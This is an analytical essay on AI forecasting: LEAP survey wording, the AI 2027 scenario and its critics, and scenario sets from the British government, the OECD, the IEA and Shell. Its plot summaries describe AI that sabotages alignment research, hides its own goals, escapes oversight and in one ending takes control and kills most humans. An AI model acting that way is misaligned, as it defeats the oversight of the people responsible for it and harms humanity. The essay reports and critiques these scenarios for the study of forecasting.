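The answers themselves can't show which influences were at work. Take an invented respondent who answers 40%, 50% and 10%, much like the median economist in the first sample. At least three sets of beliefs could lie behind her answers:

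| What shaped her answers | Her belief: slow | Moderate | Rapid | Moderate after adding a fourth scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief alone | 40% | 50% | 10% | 50% |
| Belief, with 20% of the weight on equal shares | 42% | 54% | 4% | 48% |
| Belief, with 20% of the weight on the middle scenario | 50% | 37.5% | 12.5% | 40% |

If the middle attracts her, she really thinks slow progress is the most likely, and the survey reports the wrong favourite.

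The last column shows the effect of adding a fourth scenario, in which AI in 2030 is no better than it was in 2025. That scenario should take futures only from slow, so an undistorted answer for moderate stays at 50%. With four scenarios, the middle falls between slow and moderate, and if she divides the extra weight between them, her answer for moderate drops to 40%. Researchers could easily detect a drop of that size by giving the two versions to separate groups. They would need a much bigger sample to tell 50% from 48%, and splitting off several new scenarios would be a stronger test for equal shares.

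### Was "slow" already fast?

Yarrow Bouchard, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that even the slowest scenario described very ambitious progress. In a comment on a post by the blogger titotal, Bouchard put the chance that AI would have the slow scenario's abilities by the end of 2030 at well under one in 1,000. Respondents who see this scenario labeled "slow" may conclude that it is the least they should expect and raise their forecasts.

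Bouchard's main evidence concerns household robots. The median forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting site, put a reliable general household robot in mid-2032, and an optimistic analyst at the bank Morgan Stanley expected humanoid robots for chores to take about another decade. These forecasts are fair comparisons with the slow scenario's general direction but not with its details. The scenario requires only a robot that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes, slowly, in a consistent environment and with occasional human help. A forecaster could expect such a robot by 2030 and still think a reliable general one was years away.

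Connacher Murphy, the LEAP report's first-named author, replied in a personal capacity that "best matching" covers futures slower than the slow scenario. That answers part of the objection, because Bouchard can consistently give the slow scenario's full description a probability of 0.1% and a 95% chance of being the best match. But it doesn't address the worry that the description raises other people's expectations. It also means that a 28% answer for slow covers everything from complete stagnation to a world with dishwasher robots.

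The two sides also disagreed about what AI could already do. Murphy said that some people thought the world had reached the slow scenario by 2025. In the report's original text, Murphy and colleagues summarised that scenario as a future in which progress would "plateau at close-to-current levels". Bouchard thought the same scenario described something close to artificial general intelligence. If panellists differed as much, two of them could each give the slow scenario a 30% probability while picturing very different futures.

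One commenter proposed defining the slow scenario as no significant improvement since 2025, and asking about current abilities separately. Murphy said the team had tried versions with a section on current abilities, but longer surveys tire respondents and make their answers worse. But a short version of the proposal would add only one sentence, and would give the scale a lowest point that everybody could recognise.

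Bouchard aptly compared a single-format survey to a drug trial without a control group. The scenario could be too ambitious without influencing anyone's answer, or reasonable and still influence many answers, and researchers can't distinguish these cases with only one version of the question. Bouchard cited the institute's own 2023 test, in which changing the format greatly changed estimates of extinction risk. That test is a reason to run a comparison here, but it doesn't show whether the format affected this survey.

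### A share of votes reported as a probability

Bouchard also noticed a problem with how LEAP's report interpreted its 23% figure, and titotal analysed it in detail and raised it with the institute. Panellists had predicted what percentage of the panel would choose the rapid scenario, but the result was reported as the average expert seeing a 23% chance that the world would most closely resemble that scenario.

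An example adapted from one by titotal shows the difference. Suppose a respondent thinks rapid progress is 23% likely. She expects 90 out of 100 panellists to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20 to choose it if it doesn't.

- Her probability of rapid progress is 23%.
- Her probability that rapid will be the most common choice is also 23%, because 90 votes would win and 20 would not.
- The share of votes she expects for rapid is 36%, since 23% of 90 plus 77% of 20 is about 36.

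On these assumptions, the vote share is much higher than her belief. Her best answer also depends on the scoring rule. It is 36% under squared error, which titotal says the institute uses, and 20% under absolute error, because 20% is the share in the more likely of her two futures.

The economic survey's question about the most common choice comes closer to measuring her belief, but doesn't measure it exactly. If she thinks the panel as a whole has a 10% chance of missing rapid progress and a 20% chance of reporting it when there was none, she should answer 36% here too. Karger and colleagues did at least tell respondents to allow for uncertainty both about what AI will be able to do and about how much experts will disagree in describing it.

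Many LEAP panellists may never have made these calculations. The question was more than three pages long, mostly scenario text, and didn't repeat at the end what respondents should estimate. One superforecaster, David Mathers, admitted he had misread it. titotal concluded that nobody can know which question people answered, so the 23% is hard to interpret even when it is described correctly.

The institute changed the report within a month. It now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose rapid. Its researchers still defended the design, because people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, and a vote gives the institute a definite result to score forecasts against. Ezra Karger, who worked on both surveys, gave the example of a stubborn expert called Bob who will call any future rapid. Asking Bob to predict his colleagues' choices can produce useful information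 that his own opinion would not. Karger also thought the error had little effect on the report's main findings, each of which rests on several pieces of evidence.

titotal accepted that last point but replied that one number can't separate Bob's view of AI from his view of the panel. A person who predicts a 50% vote for rapid may be unsure about AI and trust the panel, or may think the panel votes at random. titotal suggested asking for the probability of each kind of progress first, and then adding a question about the panel that the institute could score. This seems clearly better. It costs one extra question and gives readers the figure they thought they were getting.

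The qualifications are also easy to lose when survey results are reported. In their summary of the economic survey, Karger and colleagues write that economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance of "materializing", although they explain elsewhere in the summary that 14% is the chance that the rapid scenario will be the closest match.

The wording may explain why LEAP's figures for rapid are higher in the first wave, because a vote share tends to exceed a low probability. The February wave was an abridged version of the economic survey, so it probably used the same wording, yet LEAP's economists gave rapid twice the median of the other group. If the wording was the same, something else caused the gap between the two groups.

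### Checking the answers against other forecasts

LEAP's later questions are the closest available example of a second format. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a survey wave from April and May 2026, in which panellists forecast when AI would reach particular levels.

The median expert gave a 50% chance that by 2030 some model would succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The moderate scenario requires far more, with AI handling almost all freelance software jobs of up to five days. Yet in February the median expert on the same panel had given the moderate scenario about 50% and the rapid one 20%. That combined 70% would be hard to reconcile with even odds on eight-hour tasks if panellists had required the scenario's software item to come true as written.

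Most of them probably treated the five-day jobs as a rough indication, which the best-match instruction allows. They may also have expected moderate or rapid progress in other fields, considered the benchmark's tasks harder than typical freelance work, or been inconsistent. Whichever is true, 70% is a poor estimate of the chance that AI will do everything in the moderate scenario.

The forecasts for artificial general intelligence support the same conclusion. The institute defined it as AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost. The experts' median forecasts were an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such AI existed before 2100 and, if so, a 25% chance that it would arrive by 2039. Multiplying the two gives 20% by 2039. The same panel's median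 for rapid progress was also 20%, but for 2030. The rapid scenario sets a somewhat lower bar, and multiplying medians is crude, but the nine-year difference suggests that many people counted worlds as rapid progress even if AI fell well short of rivaling the best human minds.

In that wave the institute also asked when the rapid scenario itself would arrive. The answers would allow a more direct comparison, but the institute's published highlights don't include them. In November 2025 Murphy wrote that LEAP was testing how framing affected responses and would share the results. The institute's posts on the three waves from April to July 2026 don't report any results from those tests.

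The institute has also used the scenarios as conditions for other forecasts. In its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 2% chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress to 2030 is slow, and 10% if it is rapid. In its *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median forecast for US life expectancy in 2100 is 85 years if progress is slow and 95 if it is rapid.

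A single overall forecast requires weighting these figures by the scenarios' probabilities, so any distortion in those probabilities also distorts the forecast. If someone treats every future that isn't rapid as slow, a 10% chance of rapid progress gives an overall catastrophe risk of 2.8%, and a 20% chance gives 3.6%. The difference between the two samples of economists would raise the estimated risk by more than a quarter.

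Other findings depend less on these probabilities. Karger and colleagues found that the difference between the rapid scenario and the other two accounted for under 5% of the variation in experts' forecasts of economic growth in 2050. By a rough calculation from their method, raising the probability of rapid progress from 15% to 30% would increase this share to about 7%. Their conclusion that experts disagree mainly about what capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how fast it will arrive, would therefore hold even if the survey format had a large effect on the probabilities.

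### The scenarios beside the AI of late 2026

Four years before the date they describe, the scenarios already fit some fields badly.

AI has advanced furthest in research. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 rarely finds new and workable solutions to difficult problems. By late 2026, AI had solved several of the most famous open problems in mathematics, including, in November, the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. In LEAP's early waves, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve one of these seven problems by 2040, and a quarter of experts gave less than 30%. In mathematics, AI now looks more like the rapid scenario, in which AI does years of research in much less time. This is harder to say of science as a whole, since the rapid scenario also includes bespoke cancer cures and materials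 that revolutionise energy storage.

In software, the best models often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. This meets or exceeds the slow scenario's standard, which is about half of eight-hour jobs. The models are not yet reliable enough to meet the moderate scenario's standard, which is almost all jobs of up to five days, done with professional reliability. Progress on the benchmark was faster than short-range forecasts predicted. In spring 2026, the median expert expected AI to reach 80% success on 3.4-hour tasks by the end of the year. Before that survey closed, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3.1 hours.

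Agency is harder to match to a scenario. Models now work for long periods, alone or in large teams, well beyond the hour-long assistant tasks of the slow scenario. But in the moderate scenario, AI reliably manages a business's suppliers, budgets and unexpected problems, and success at coding doesn't show that models can do this.

Creative work has no comparable test. The scenarios refer to songs that listeners judge blind and novels that publishers would accept, so two panellists could disagree about whether the same AI system had met the standard in 2030. Bouchard observed that people already differ over whether "writing a novel" means producing a long text or one that readers like.

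Robots are probably still closest to the slow scenario, and may not yet meet even its modest requirements, so Bouchard's criticism holds up best there. It holds up poorly in mathematics and software, where much of what the slow scenario describes for 2030 had arrived by 2026. But the 0.1% estimate was for the whole list, so progress in mathematics doesn't refute it as long as robots fall short.

A panel choosing the best match today would face the same mixture as in the averaging example. With mathematics near rapid and robots near slow, moderate could win the vote although it describes neither. A panellist who cared most about scientific discovery might choose rapid, and one who cared most about housework might choose slow. Karger and colleagues asked respondents to divide 100 points among the five fields according to how much each would matter for the economy, but did not ask how much each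 should count in choosing a scenario.

The slow scenario has also become awkward to use for new conditional forecasts. In it, AI in 2030 rarely solves hard problems, but AI was already solving them in 2026. Panellists in future waves who are asked about this scenario will have to either suppose that AI has lost this ability or ignore that part of the description, and their forecasts will depend on which they do.

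## AI 2027: one detailed and dated story

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025. It tells one long story with dates, whereas respondents to the two surveys divided their probability among three scenarios. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote the story with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote it in a livelier style.

The story opens in mid-2025 and moves forward a few months at a time until 2027, which it covers month by month. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses its own AI agents to speed up AI research. By early 2026, the agents make its algorithmic progress 50% faster. In early 2027, as AI comes close to automating all coding, China steals the company's best model. Each generation of AI then helps build the next, and within about a year AI is far better than the best humans at every cognitive task.

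Meanwhile, staff find signs that the AI is sabotaging the research meant to keep its goals in line with theirs. An employee quits and leaks a memo about this to the *New York Times*. A committee of officials and company staff votes on whether to slow down, and the story splits into two endings at this vote. In the "race" ending, AI gradually takes control of everything and in 2030 kills almost all humans with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, the company spends a few months switching to safer methods, which turn out to work.

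The story comes with supporting forecasts on computing power, security, the AI's goals, when AI will automate coding, and how quickly superintelligence will follow. A panel beside the text shows figures for each date, such as $35 billion in revenue for OpenBrain in 2026.

### A best guess that is probably wrong

AI 2027 describes its scenario as a best guess and also as "one of many possible futures". Both descriptions can be true, because even the most likely future can have a low probability.

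In a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), Lifland said the team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail. On the biggest questions, such as timing, government involvement and whether AI would turn against people, they wrote what they considered most likely. They then added details they knew were unlikely. Lifland recalled giving only a 10% or 20% probability to the particular goals the story's AI ends up with.

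Choosing the most likely event at every step would not have produced a realistic story either. If some extraordinary event has a 3% chance of happening each month, this method would leave it out every month, even though the chance of at least one such event in three years is about 67%. The authors tried to avoid writing an unusually calm story, and Lifland thinks they should have included more surprises. Each surprise makes the story's general character more realistic but its exact sequence of events less probable.

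The year in the title was the authors' modal (single most likely) year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), but their medians were later. Someone might give 10% to the years before 2027, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 10% to 2029, and spread the other 45% thinly over later years. Her most likely year is 2027, although she thinks there is a 70% chance that AGI will arrive after it or never.

The authors also trusted the early part of the story more than the rest. Up to the end of 2026 they mostly extended existing trends. After that, AI's own contribution to AI research makes events much harder to predict. In the story, AI takes a year to go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at everything, but they thought this could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from about ten weeks to five years.

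### The exact path and the general outcome

A person who finds *AI 2027* believable may think that events will follow the path it describes, or only that the future will be broadly similar, with AI soon surpassing people and possibly escaping their control. The second claim can be far more likely than the first.

Suppose, for illustration, that the path has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones have. The chance of all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. But if a step didn't happen, other events could often have the same effect. If China failed to steal the model, for example, its own researchers might catch up, or a second American company might keep OpenBrain racing.

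| Chance that a substitute replaces a missing step | Chance of getting past each step | Exact path | General outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 11% | 11% |
| 25% | 85% | 11% | 20% |
| 75% | 95% | 11% | 60% |

In the last row, 1,024 different combinations of original steps and substitutes lead to the general outcome. The published story is the most likely combination, but it accounts for less than a fifth of the outcome's 60% probability. The probability of the exact path is therefore a minimum for the probability of the general outcome, but little else can be inferred from it.

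AI Futures Project's role-playing exercises illustrate how differently the story could unfold. According to the group's *About Us*, it has run more than 30 sessions that begin in April 2027 of the story, the last point at which the story feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction". Most sessions end with superintelligence, though the AI follows human intentions in only some of them. Sometimes China invades Taiwan, and a few sessions have ended in a world war. The sessions can't be used to estimate how likely superintelligence is, because every one begins just after a company has built a superhuman coder.

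Readers can confuse the claim about the general outcome with the claim about the exact path. If they find the outcome plausible, they may give the path too much credit, and if they find one detail absurd, such as the biological weapon, they may dismiss the outcome too. Lifland recognised the second danger when he said that each extraordinary event gives critics more ammunition.

### Eight lottery tickets

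Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, argues in *The “AI 2027” Scenario* that the story persuades through narrative technique rather than forecasting. He agrees with its authors that the world is unprepared for superhuman AI, but the story reminds him of the Linda problem, in which most people judged the more detailed description more likely. He also objects that the authors neither describe other scenarios nor estimate how likely they are. In a footnote, he acknowledges the story's second ending and explains that his comments are about the darker one.

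The Linda problem is a reasonable warning for anyone reading a long, vivid forecast, but Marcus gives no evidence that readers of AI 2027 made the same error. A reader would make it if she thought the whole "race" ending was more likely than one of its parts, such as superhuman coding in 2027. If the story raised her probability of superhuman AI by 2030 from 10% to 30%, she would not have broken any rule of probability. Either the vivid writing or a good argument might have persuaded her.

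To show how unlikely the story is, Marcus supposes that it needs eight separate things to happen, gives each a 5% chance and treats them as independent. The product is about 1 in 26 billion, which he calls indistinguishable from zero. He calls 5% generous but doesn't derive it, and the result depends almost entirely on it. At 50% each, the product would be 0.4%, and at 80% it would be 17%.

The eight things are also unlikely to be independent. Lifland told AXRP that if AI automates coding soon, that will suggest the job needed relatively little computing power and research. The remaining steps to superintelligence would then probably need less too. Carlsmith's chain of premises raised the same difficulty.

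Marcus also says in one place that a late step would delay the whole timeline, and in another that the scenario would fail if a step never happened. A delay affects only the date. If superintelligence arrived in 2031 by much the same route, the exact forecast would be wrong, but the general one would be right. Marcus highly doubts that AGI will arrive within three years, but says he can't promise that it won't within ten.

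One of his own forecasts, that AI research agents would remain error-prone demonstrations for years, has done badly. In November 2026 METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. That estimate supports an early step in the story, but it is not evidence about whether vivid detail makes readers judge the later steps too likely.

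### Where the date came from

The blogger titotal, a computational physicist who also analysed LEAP's vote-share question, examined the model behind the timelines forecast. He objects that a gripping story and impressive-looking research make the date seem better supported than it is.

The model extrapolated AI's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take a person. In one of the model's two main versions, the horizon first doubles in 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The first ten doublings then take about 29 months, the next ten take about 10 months, and all the rest, however many there are, take under 6 months. The total is

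4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + … = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

The horizon becomes infinite after 45 months whether AI starts with tasks of 15 minutes or 15 billionths of a second, so in this version the early date depends much more on the choice of curve than on the starting point. titotal also fitted two curves that matched the past data almost equally well. One reached infinity by 2030, while the other reached a horizon of only a few months.

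Lifland told AXRP that titotal had found real problems and that the team changed the model in response, but he rejected titotal's dismissal of this kind of work. He still expects the horizon to become infinite eventually, because an AI that surpasses people at everything should succeed at tasks of any length. But he said the curve's shape is hard to choose, and that this is one of the method's two biggest limitations. He had set it partly by asking himself how much harder, for example, a 500-year task is than a 100-year one.

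A calculation like this turns the forecasters' intuitions into a date, which can help critics see which intuition to dispute. But the date is no more certain than the intuitions, and titotal is right that the charts can hide this.

The order in which the team worked strengthens his point. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 when they began writing in early 2024. The timelines forecast came later and, according to Lifland, mainly explained the team's reasoning. Moving the events to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of rewriting. The published model did not produce the year 2027, though the story's figures for computing power did come directly from a forecast.

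### Later, then earlier again

After AI 2027 was published, its authors moved their median dates later, then earlier. They also changed which milestones they forecast. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A superhuman AI researcher meets a similar standard for research staff.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
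|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | about 2031 |
| Around the start of 2026 | AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
| Around the start of 2026 | Automated coder | late 2029 | 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 | earlier by a similar amount |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | probably 2027 | probably 2027 |

The AI Futures Project announced the first move towards earlier dates in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The medians do not show how unsure the authors were. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), Lifland's 80% range for the automated coder ran from June 2027 to October 2070, while Kokotajlo's ran only from January 2027 to April 2030.

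METR's estimate was the main reason for the change in November. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated from it that Anthropic was progressing 1.7 times as fast as it would without AI. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

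Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of an acceleration that large by November at under 4%. This is evidence for titotal's view that the modelling was less reliable than it looked, although in this case the forecast was too cautious.

The year in the title therefore looks more plausible in December 2026 than it did a year earlier, but events have not followed the scenario's path. In August the authors estimated that reality was moving 70% to 90% as fast as the scenario. In November they estimated that the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of it. Events can be behind the scenario on some measures, ahead on another, and still be heading for the same general outcome.

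### Why write it down in such detail?

AI 2027 defends its detail mainly by arguing that vague forecasts let people overlook difficulties. Its writers tried for some time to write a happy ending in which solving the control problem took longer than two or three months. They gave up because they couldn't find a realistic way for governments and companies to hold back for that long. A general statement such as "the leading company slows down until AI is safe" would have hidden this difficulty. Their conclusion is still a judgment about politics, and other writers might have found a way.

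A detailed story also gives critics something specific to dispute. The AI Futures Project offered $100 for finding an error, at least $250 for changing the authors' minds on an important forecast, and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario. David Abecassis, who had commented on early drafts, wrote an alternate branch of the story. Other people submitted scenarios, but Lifland told AXRP that these were less exciting than the team had hoped. He was disappointed that so little good work had built on the original, given how much attention it received.

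The lack of well-known rivals matters for Marcus's objection because readers can compare one detailed future with another more easily than with a general warning that things might go differently. The group's next scenario, *AI 2040*, doesn't fill this gap. A rival to *AI 2027* would have to forecast what will happen, and Lifland described *AI 2040* before publication as at least partly a picture of what governments should do.

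Specific dates also make it possible to check a story against events, whereas a forecast that AI would "advance rapidly" is too vague to fail such a check. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the story's first months with events and found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace and that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. By July 2026, more data had raised the estimated pace to about 75%.

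The authors graded their own work, and the result depended on how they combined the measures. Averaging the individual predictions gave 75% in the first assessment instead of 65%. The scenario's early months also relied most on existing trends, so success there is weak evidence for its claims about the committee's vote or the AI's goals, where vivid writing seems most likely to mislead.

### What readers took from it

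Many readers remembered the year better than the uncertainty around it. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, published in January 2026, objects that news articles implied the authors had been confident about 2027, and says they "certainly cannot confidently predict a specific year". When Kokotajlo made the same point in a discussion on AI Futures Project's blog, a reader replied that many others had also taken 2027 as a confident forecast, and that the group had become known for the number.

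Lifland accepts that the title contributed to this. He also believes that many readers came to think, correctly in his view, that AI could advance quickly. These are his impressions, and he mentioned no measurement of what readers believed before and after. The story is popular, and US Vice President JD Vance says he has read it, but a forecast can spread widely because it is vivid, because it is well argued, or both.

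Even if a study found that readers' beliefs changed, that would not by itself show a bias, because *AI 2027* contains evidence as well as a plot. A fair test would give one group the story and another a plain report with the same data, arguments and forecasts. If the first group gave a higher probability to superhuman AI by 2030, the difference would come from the storytelling. The researchers could ask a third group for the probability of the whole race ending. If that group's average was higher than the first group's average for superhuman AI by 2030, readers would be making the same error as the forecasters in Istanbul.

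### Two endings with the same beginning

The team wrote the race ending first and considered it more likely. They added the other ending partly to show what success might look like, and partly because they worried that a single ending would make them seem too confident. A second ending may well weaken readers' belief in the first, as explaining a second outcome did for participants in Hirt and Markman's experiments, but Lifland presented this as a worry about readers, not as something the team had tested.

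The two endings also leave out most of the alternatives. In both, AI automates its own research in 2027, China steals the model, and a committee has to decide what to do. Neither shows progress stalling in 2026 or taking until 2045 to reach that point. A reader who takes the two endings as the full range of possibilities may become less sure whether humanity survives and more sure that the crisis comes in 2027.

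Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance that events will reach the committee's vote by the end of 2027, and a 70% chance of the race ending if they do. Her probabilities are then 14% for the race ending, 6% for the slowdown, and 80% for futures that the story doesn't describe. If she forgets about those other futures, as the students did with the faults missing from the car diagram, she will give the two endings 70% and 30%, each five times too high.

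The slowdown ending could also make safety look easier to achieve than its authors believe it is. In the story, one vote and a few months of extra work are enough. Lifland said on the AXRP podcast that humanity barely gets by in this version, and that the company has too little time to be confident its methods have worked. A reader who sees one disaster and one success may conclude that the vote alone determines the outcome, although the authors thought a world that voted to slow down would still need a lot of luck.

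## AI scenario sets from governments and companies

*AI 2027* tells one story with two endings. Governments and companies more often publish several scenarios side by side, and four recent sets differ considerably in design.

The Government Office for Science published the current version of its five British scenarios in June 2026. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) is an OECD working paper that doesn't represent the organisation's official views. The International Energy Agency (IEA) projected how much electricity the world's data centres will use in *Energy and AI* (2025). Shell's *The 2025 Energy Security Scenarios* (2025) reworks two existing energy scenarios for a world that uses AI and adds a third.

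| | Government Office for Science | Hobbs and colleagues | IEA | Shell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | Five | Four, with two variants each | Four | Three |
| On one scale? | No: three speeds of progress, plus other differences | Yes, from stalling to accelerating | Results yes (electricity use), causes no | No |
| Names | Evocative: "Slow Burn", "Take-Off" | Descriptive: "Progress Slows" | Mixed: "Base", "Headwinds" | Evocative: "Surge", "Archipelagos" |
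| Base case? | No | No | Yes | No |
| Numerical probabilities? | No | No | No | No |
| Stagnation? | No | Yes | Electricity use levels off after 2030 | Security concerns hold technology back |
| Very fast progress? | Yes | Yes | Fast adoption of AI | Strong growth thanks to AI |
| Equal detail? | Nearly: same headings for all | Yes: five pages each | No: most for the Base Case | Two open-ended stories, one that works back from a climate target |

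### Whether progress can stop

The British and OECD sets both run to 2030 and have similarly worded scenarios in which progress slows, continues or accelerates ("takes off" in the British version). The OECD paper also has a scenario in which progress stalls and the best systems stay roughly as they were in 2025.

The British Government Office for Science scores each scenario's AI capability from 1 to 5, and even a score of 1 means systems that are "substantially more capable" than those of 2026. The set therefore has no scenario in which AI stays near its 2026 level. In both of its slow scenarios, progress slows only after 2028.

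One of the document's key findings is that AI capabilities will continue to increase. The office bases its findings on research, expert consultation and analysis of the scenarios. The research and expert consultation may well support this finding, and AI progress since June does too. But the five scenarios can't support it, because the lowest score was set above the present level.

Hobbs and colleagues kept the scenario in which progress stalls because they thought the evidence was too weak to rule out any of their four scenarios, and the experts they consulted agreed. They used information available up to October 2025. In their stall scenario, AI in 2030 does tasks that take a person hours, usually with detailed prompting and review. The best models of late 2026 have already passed that level in software. Progress could still stall at this higher level, but neither set of scenarios describes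 that future.

Leaving out the stall also changes the other scenarios' positions. "Continues" is the middle of three speeds in the British set but the third of four in the OECD's. If readers do favour the middle, as planners claim, they would lean towards "continues" in the British set, but the OECD's has no single middle scenario.

As with the climate scenarios of 2000, the probabilities produced by equal weighting depend on how the scenarios are grouped. The fastest progress gets a 25% probability in the OECD set. In the British set, it gets 20% if the five scenarios have equal weight and 33% if the three speeds of progress have equal weight.

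### What it means for progress to "continue"

The label "Progress continues" sounds like a neutral extension of present trends. Both scenario sets use it for similar AI, which by 2030 can do many digital tasks that take a person about a month.

The Government Office for Science cites METR's measure of the longest software tasks that AI can complete about half the time. The length of these tasks rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, doubling about every three months. Hobbs and colleagues, whose data end earlier, give a doubling time of seven months.

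Even at the slower rate, AI would progress from tasks that take a person 12 hours to tasks that take a month (about 167 working hours) in spring 2028, and to tasks that take nearly two working years by the end of 2030. Judged by task length alone, both "continues" scenarios describe a slowdown.

The teams had good reasons to expect less than the trend implies. A system that fails half the time is not ready to do a job unsupervised, and software tasks are easier to specify and check than most work. The British team makes the second point, and explains that it combined several sources with expert judgement instead of extending one benchmark. But the teams still had to decide which trend to continue and how far to discount it, and readers can't see those decisions from the label. Like "business as usual" for the climate pathway RCP8.5, the label could lead readers to mistake one team's judgement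 for the default.

### Features that arrive together

The British scenarios differ in much more than speed. The Government Office for Science scores each one on six uncertainties:

| Scenario | Capability | Spread of access | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
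| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

Writing two scenarios for the same level of AI capability is a sensible way to show that technology doesn't determine everything else. Unemployment stays stable in Augmented Growth because people remain involved in most tasks, while equally capable AI pushes it to recession levels in Transformation Economy.

Take-Off is the only scenario with very fast progress. In it, the leading AI system has secretly developed its own goals, and the United States and China are in an arms race as tense as the Cold War. The set has no scenario in which AI advances this fast and stays under control.

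Suppose an official thinks very fast progress is 20% likely and that, if it happens, there is a 50% chance AI will hide its goals. Take-Off includes both, so its probability is at most 10%. The other 10% is the chance of fast progress without hidden goals, which no scenario describes. If she judges Take-Off by its title, she may answer 20% and overestimate the danger. If she judges it by its full story, she may answer 10% or less, and a colleague who sees only her number may conclude that she thinks fast progress is that unlikely.

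The authors acknowledge a similar gap. They generally assumed that more capable AI would be more widely used, although law, cost or distrust could keep adoption low. As a result, no scenario in the table combines high capability with low adoption.

Take-Off also receives slightly more detail than the others. All five stories have the same headings, but the section on what might happen by 2040 lists five developments for Take-Off, four for Transformation Economy and three for each of the rest. Like *AI 2027*, Take-Off includes a leaked memo about an AI system that tries to escape oversight. The experiments on detailed forecasts suggest such incidents could make the story more convincing, though a few extra lines in a long document may make little difference.

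The British team added Augmented Growth to the 2026 set to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities. The mixture of good and bad futures therefore isn't evidence that the team thinks they are equally likely.

Hobbs and colleagues deal with bundled features differently. They score nine abilities separately, including language, creativity and physical manipulation, and give each main scenario two variants with their own scores. "Digital-Only AI", for example, is a variant of "Progress Continues". A reader who expects excellent software and poor robots can therefore find a scenario close to her view, which the surveys with slow, moderate and rapid scenarios didn't offer. But she has to keep track of 12 descriptions instead of four.

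### Refusing numbers and still calling things likely

The reasons for not giving probabilities resemble the ones planners have given since the 1970s. The Government Office for Science distinguishes risk from deep uncertainty, which it thinks people can't resolve by collecting data or calculating probabilities. Hobbs and colleagues cite uncertainty about how AI will develop, and report that the experts they consulted had little confidence in their ability to predict it.

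This is a good reason to doubt the accuracy of probabilities given for these scenarios, though people can still give them, as hundreds of LEAP's experts did for similar scenarios. The dispute over LEAP's 23% figure also shows how easily a published number can mislead.

Some of the same documents nevertheless use words for likelihood. The British key findings include a statement that AI systems in 2030 "will likely operate even more autonomously" and another that commercial and national security pressures drive rapid and extensive adoption in "most futures". In the scores above, three of the five scenarios get a 4 or 5 for adoption. But the team chose these five for contrast, so counting them is no better a guide to probability than counting climate scenarios was. The team does warn that these findings are not predictions.

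Shell says in a cautionary note that its scenarios are "not intended to be predictions of likely future events or outcomes" and may include events that are only remotely possible. But in the key messages on the same page, it describes three things as likely: growth in oil demand of 3 to 5 million barrels a day into the early 2030s, a peak in carbon dioxide emissions from energy within a decade, and net-zero emissions at an uncertain date.

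Shell says its scenarios "indicate" that net zero is likely. One of the three, Horizon, cannot be evidence for that, because Shell assumed net zero by 2050 and then worked out how the world might get there. The company describes Horizon's details as technically possible but not necessarily plausible. Shell (2025) explains in a blog post that the other two, Surge and Archipelagos, start from present trends. If Shell's analysts think those trends make net zero likely, they may be right, but that is a forecast, and readers can fairly ask what probability they mean. Without a number, many people will take "likely" to mean about 70%, as they did in the experiments on the word.

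### A base case and three alternatives

The IEA calls one of its four projections the Base Case. Lift-Off assumes faster adoption of AI and fewer shortages of power and equipment. Headwinds assumes slower adoption, less investment and more delays. High Efficiency assumes the same demand for AI as the Base Case, but more energy-efficient chips, software and buildings.

| Case | Electricity use in 2030 (TWh) | Change from 2024 | Electricity use in 2035 (TWh) |
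|---|---|---|---|
| Lift-Off | 1,264 | +204% | 1,719 |
| Base | 946 | +127% | 1,193 |
| High Efficiency | 792 | +90% | 972 |
| Headwinds | 669 | +61% | 707 |

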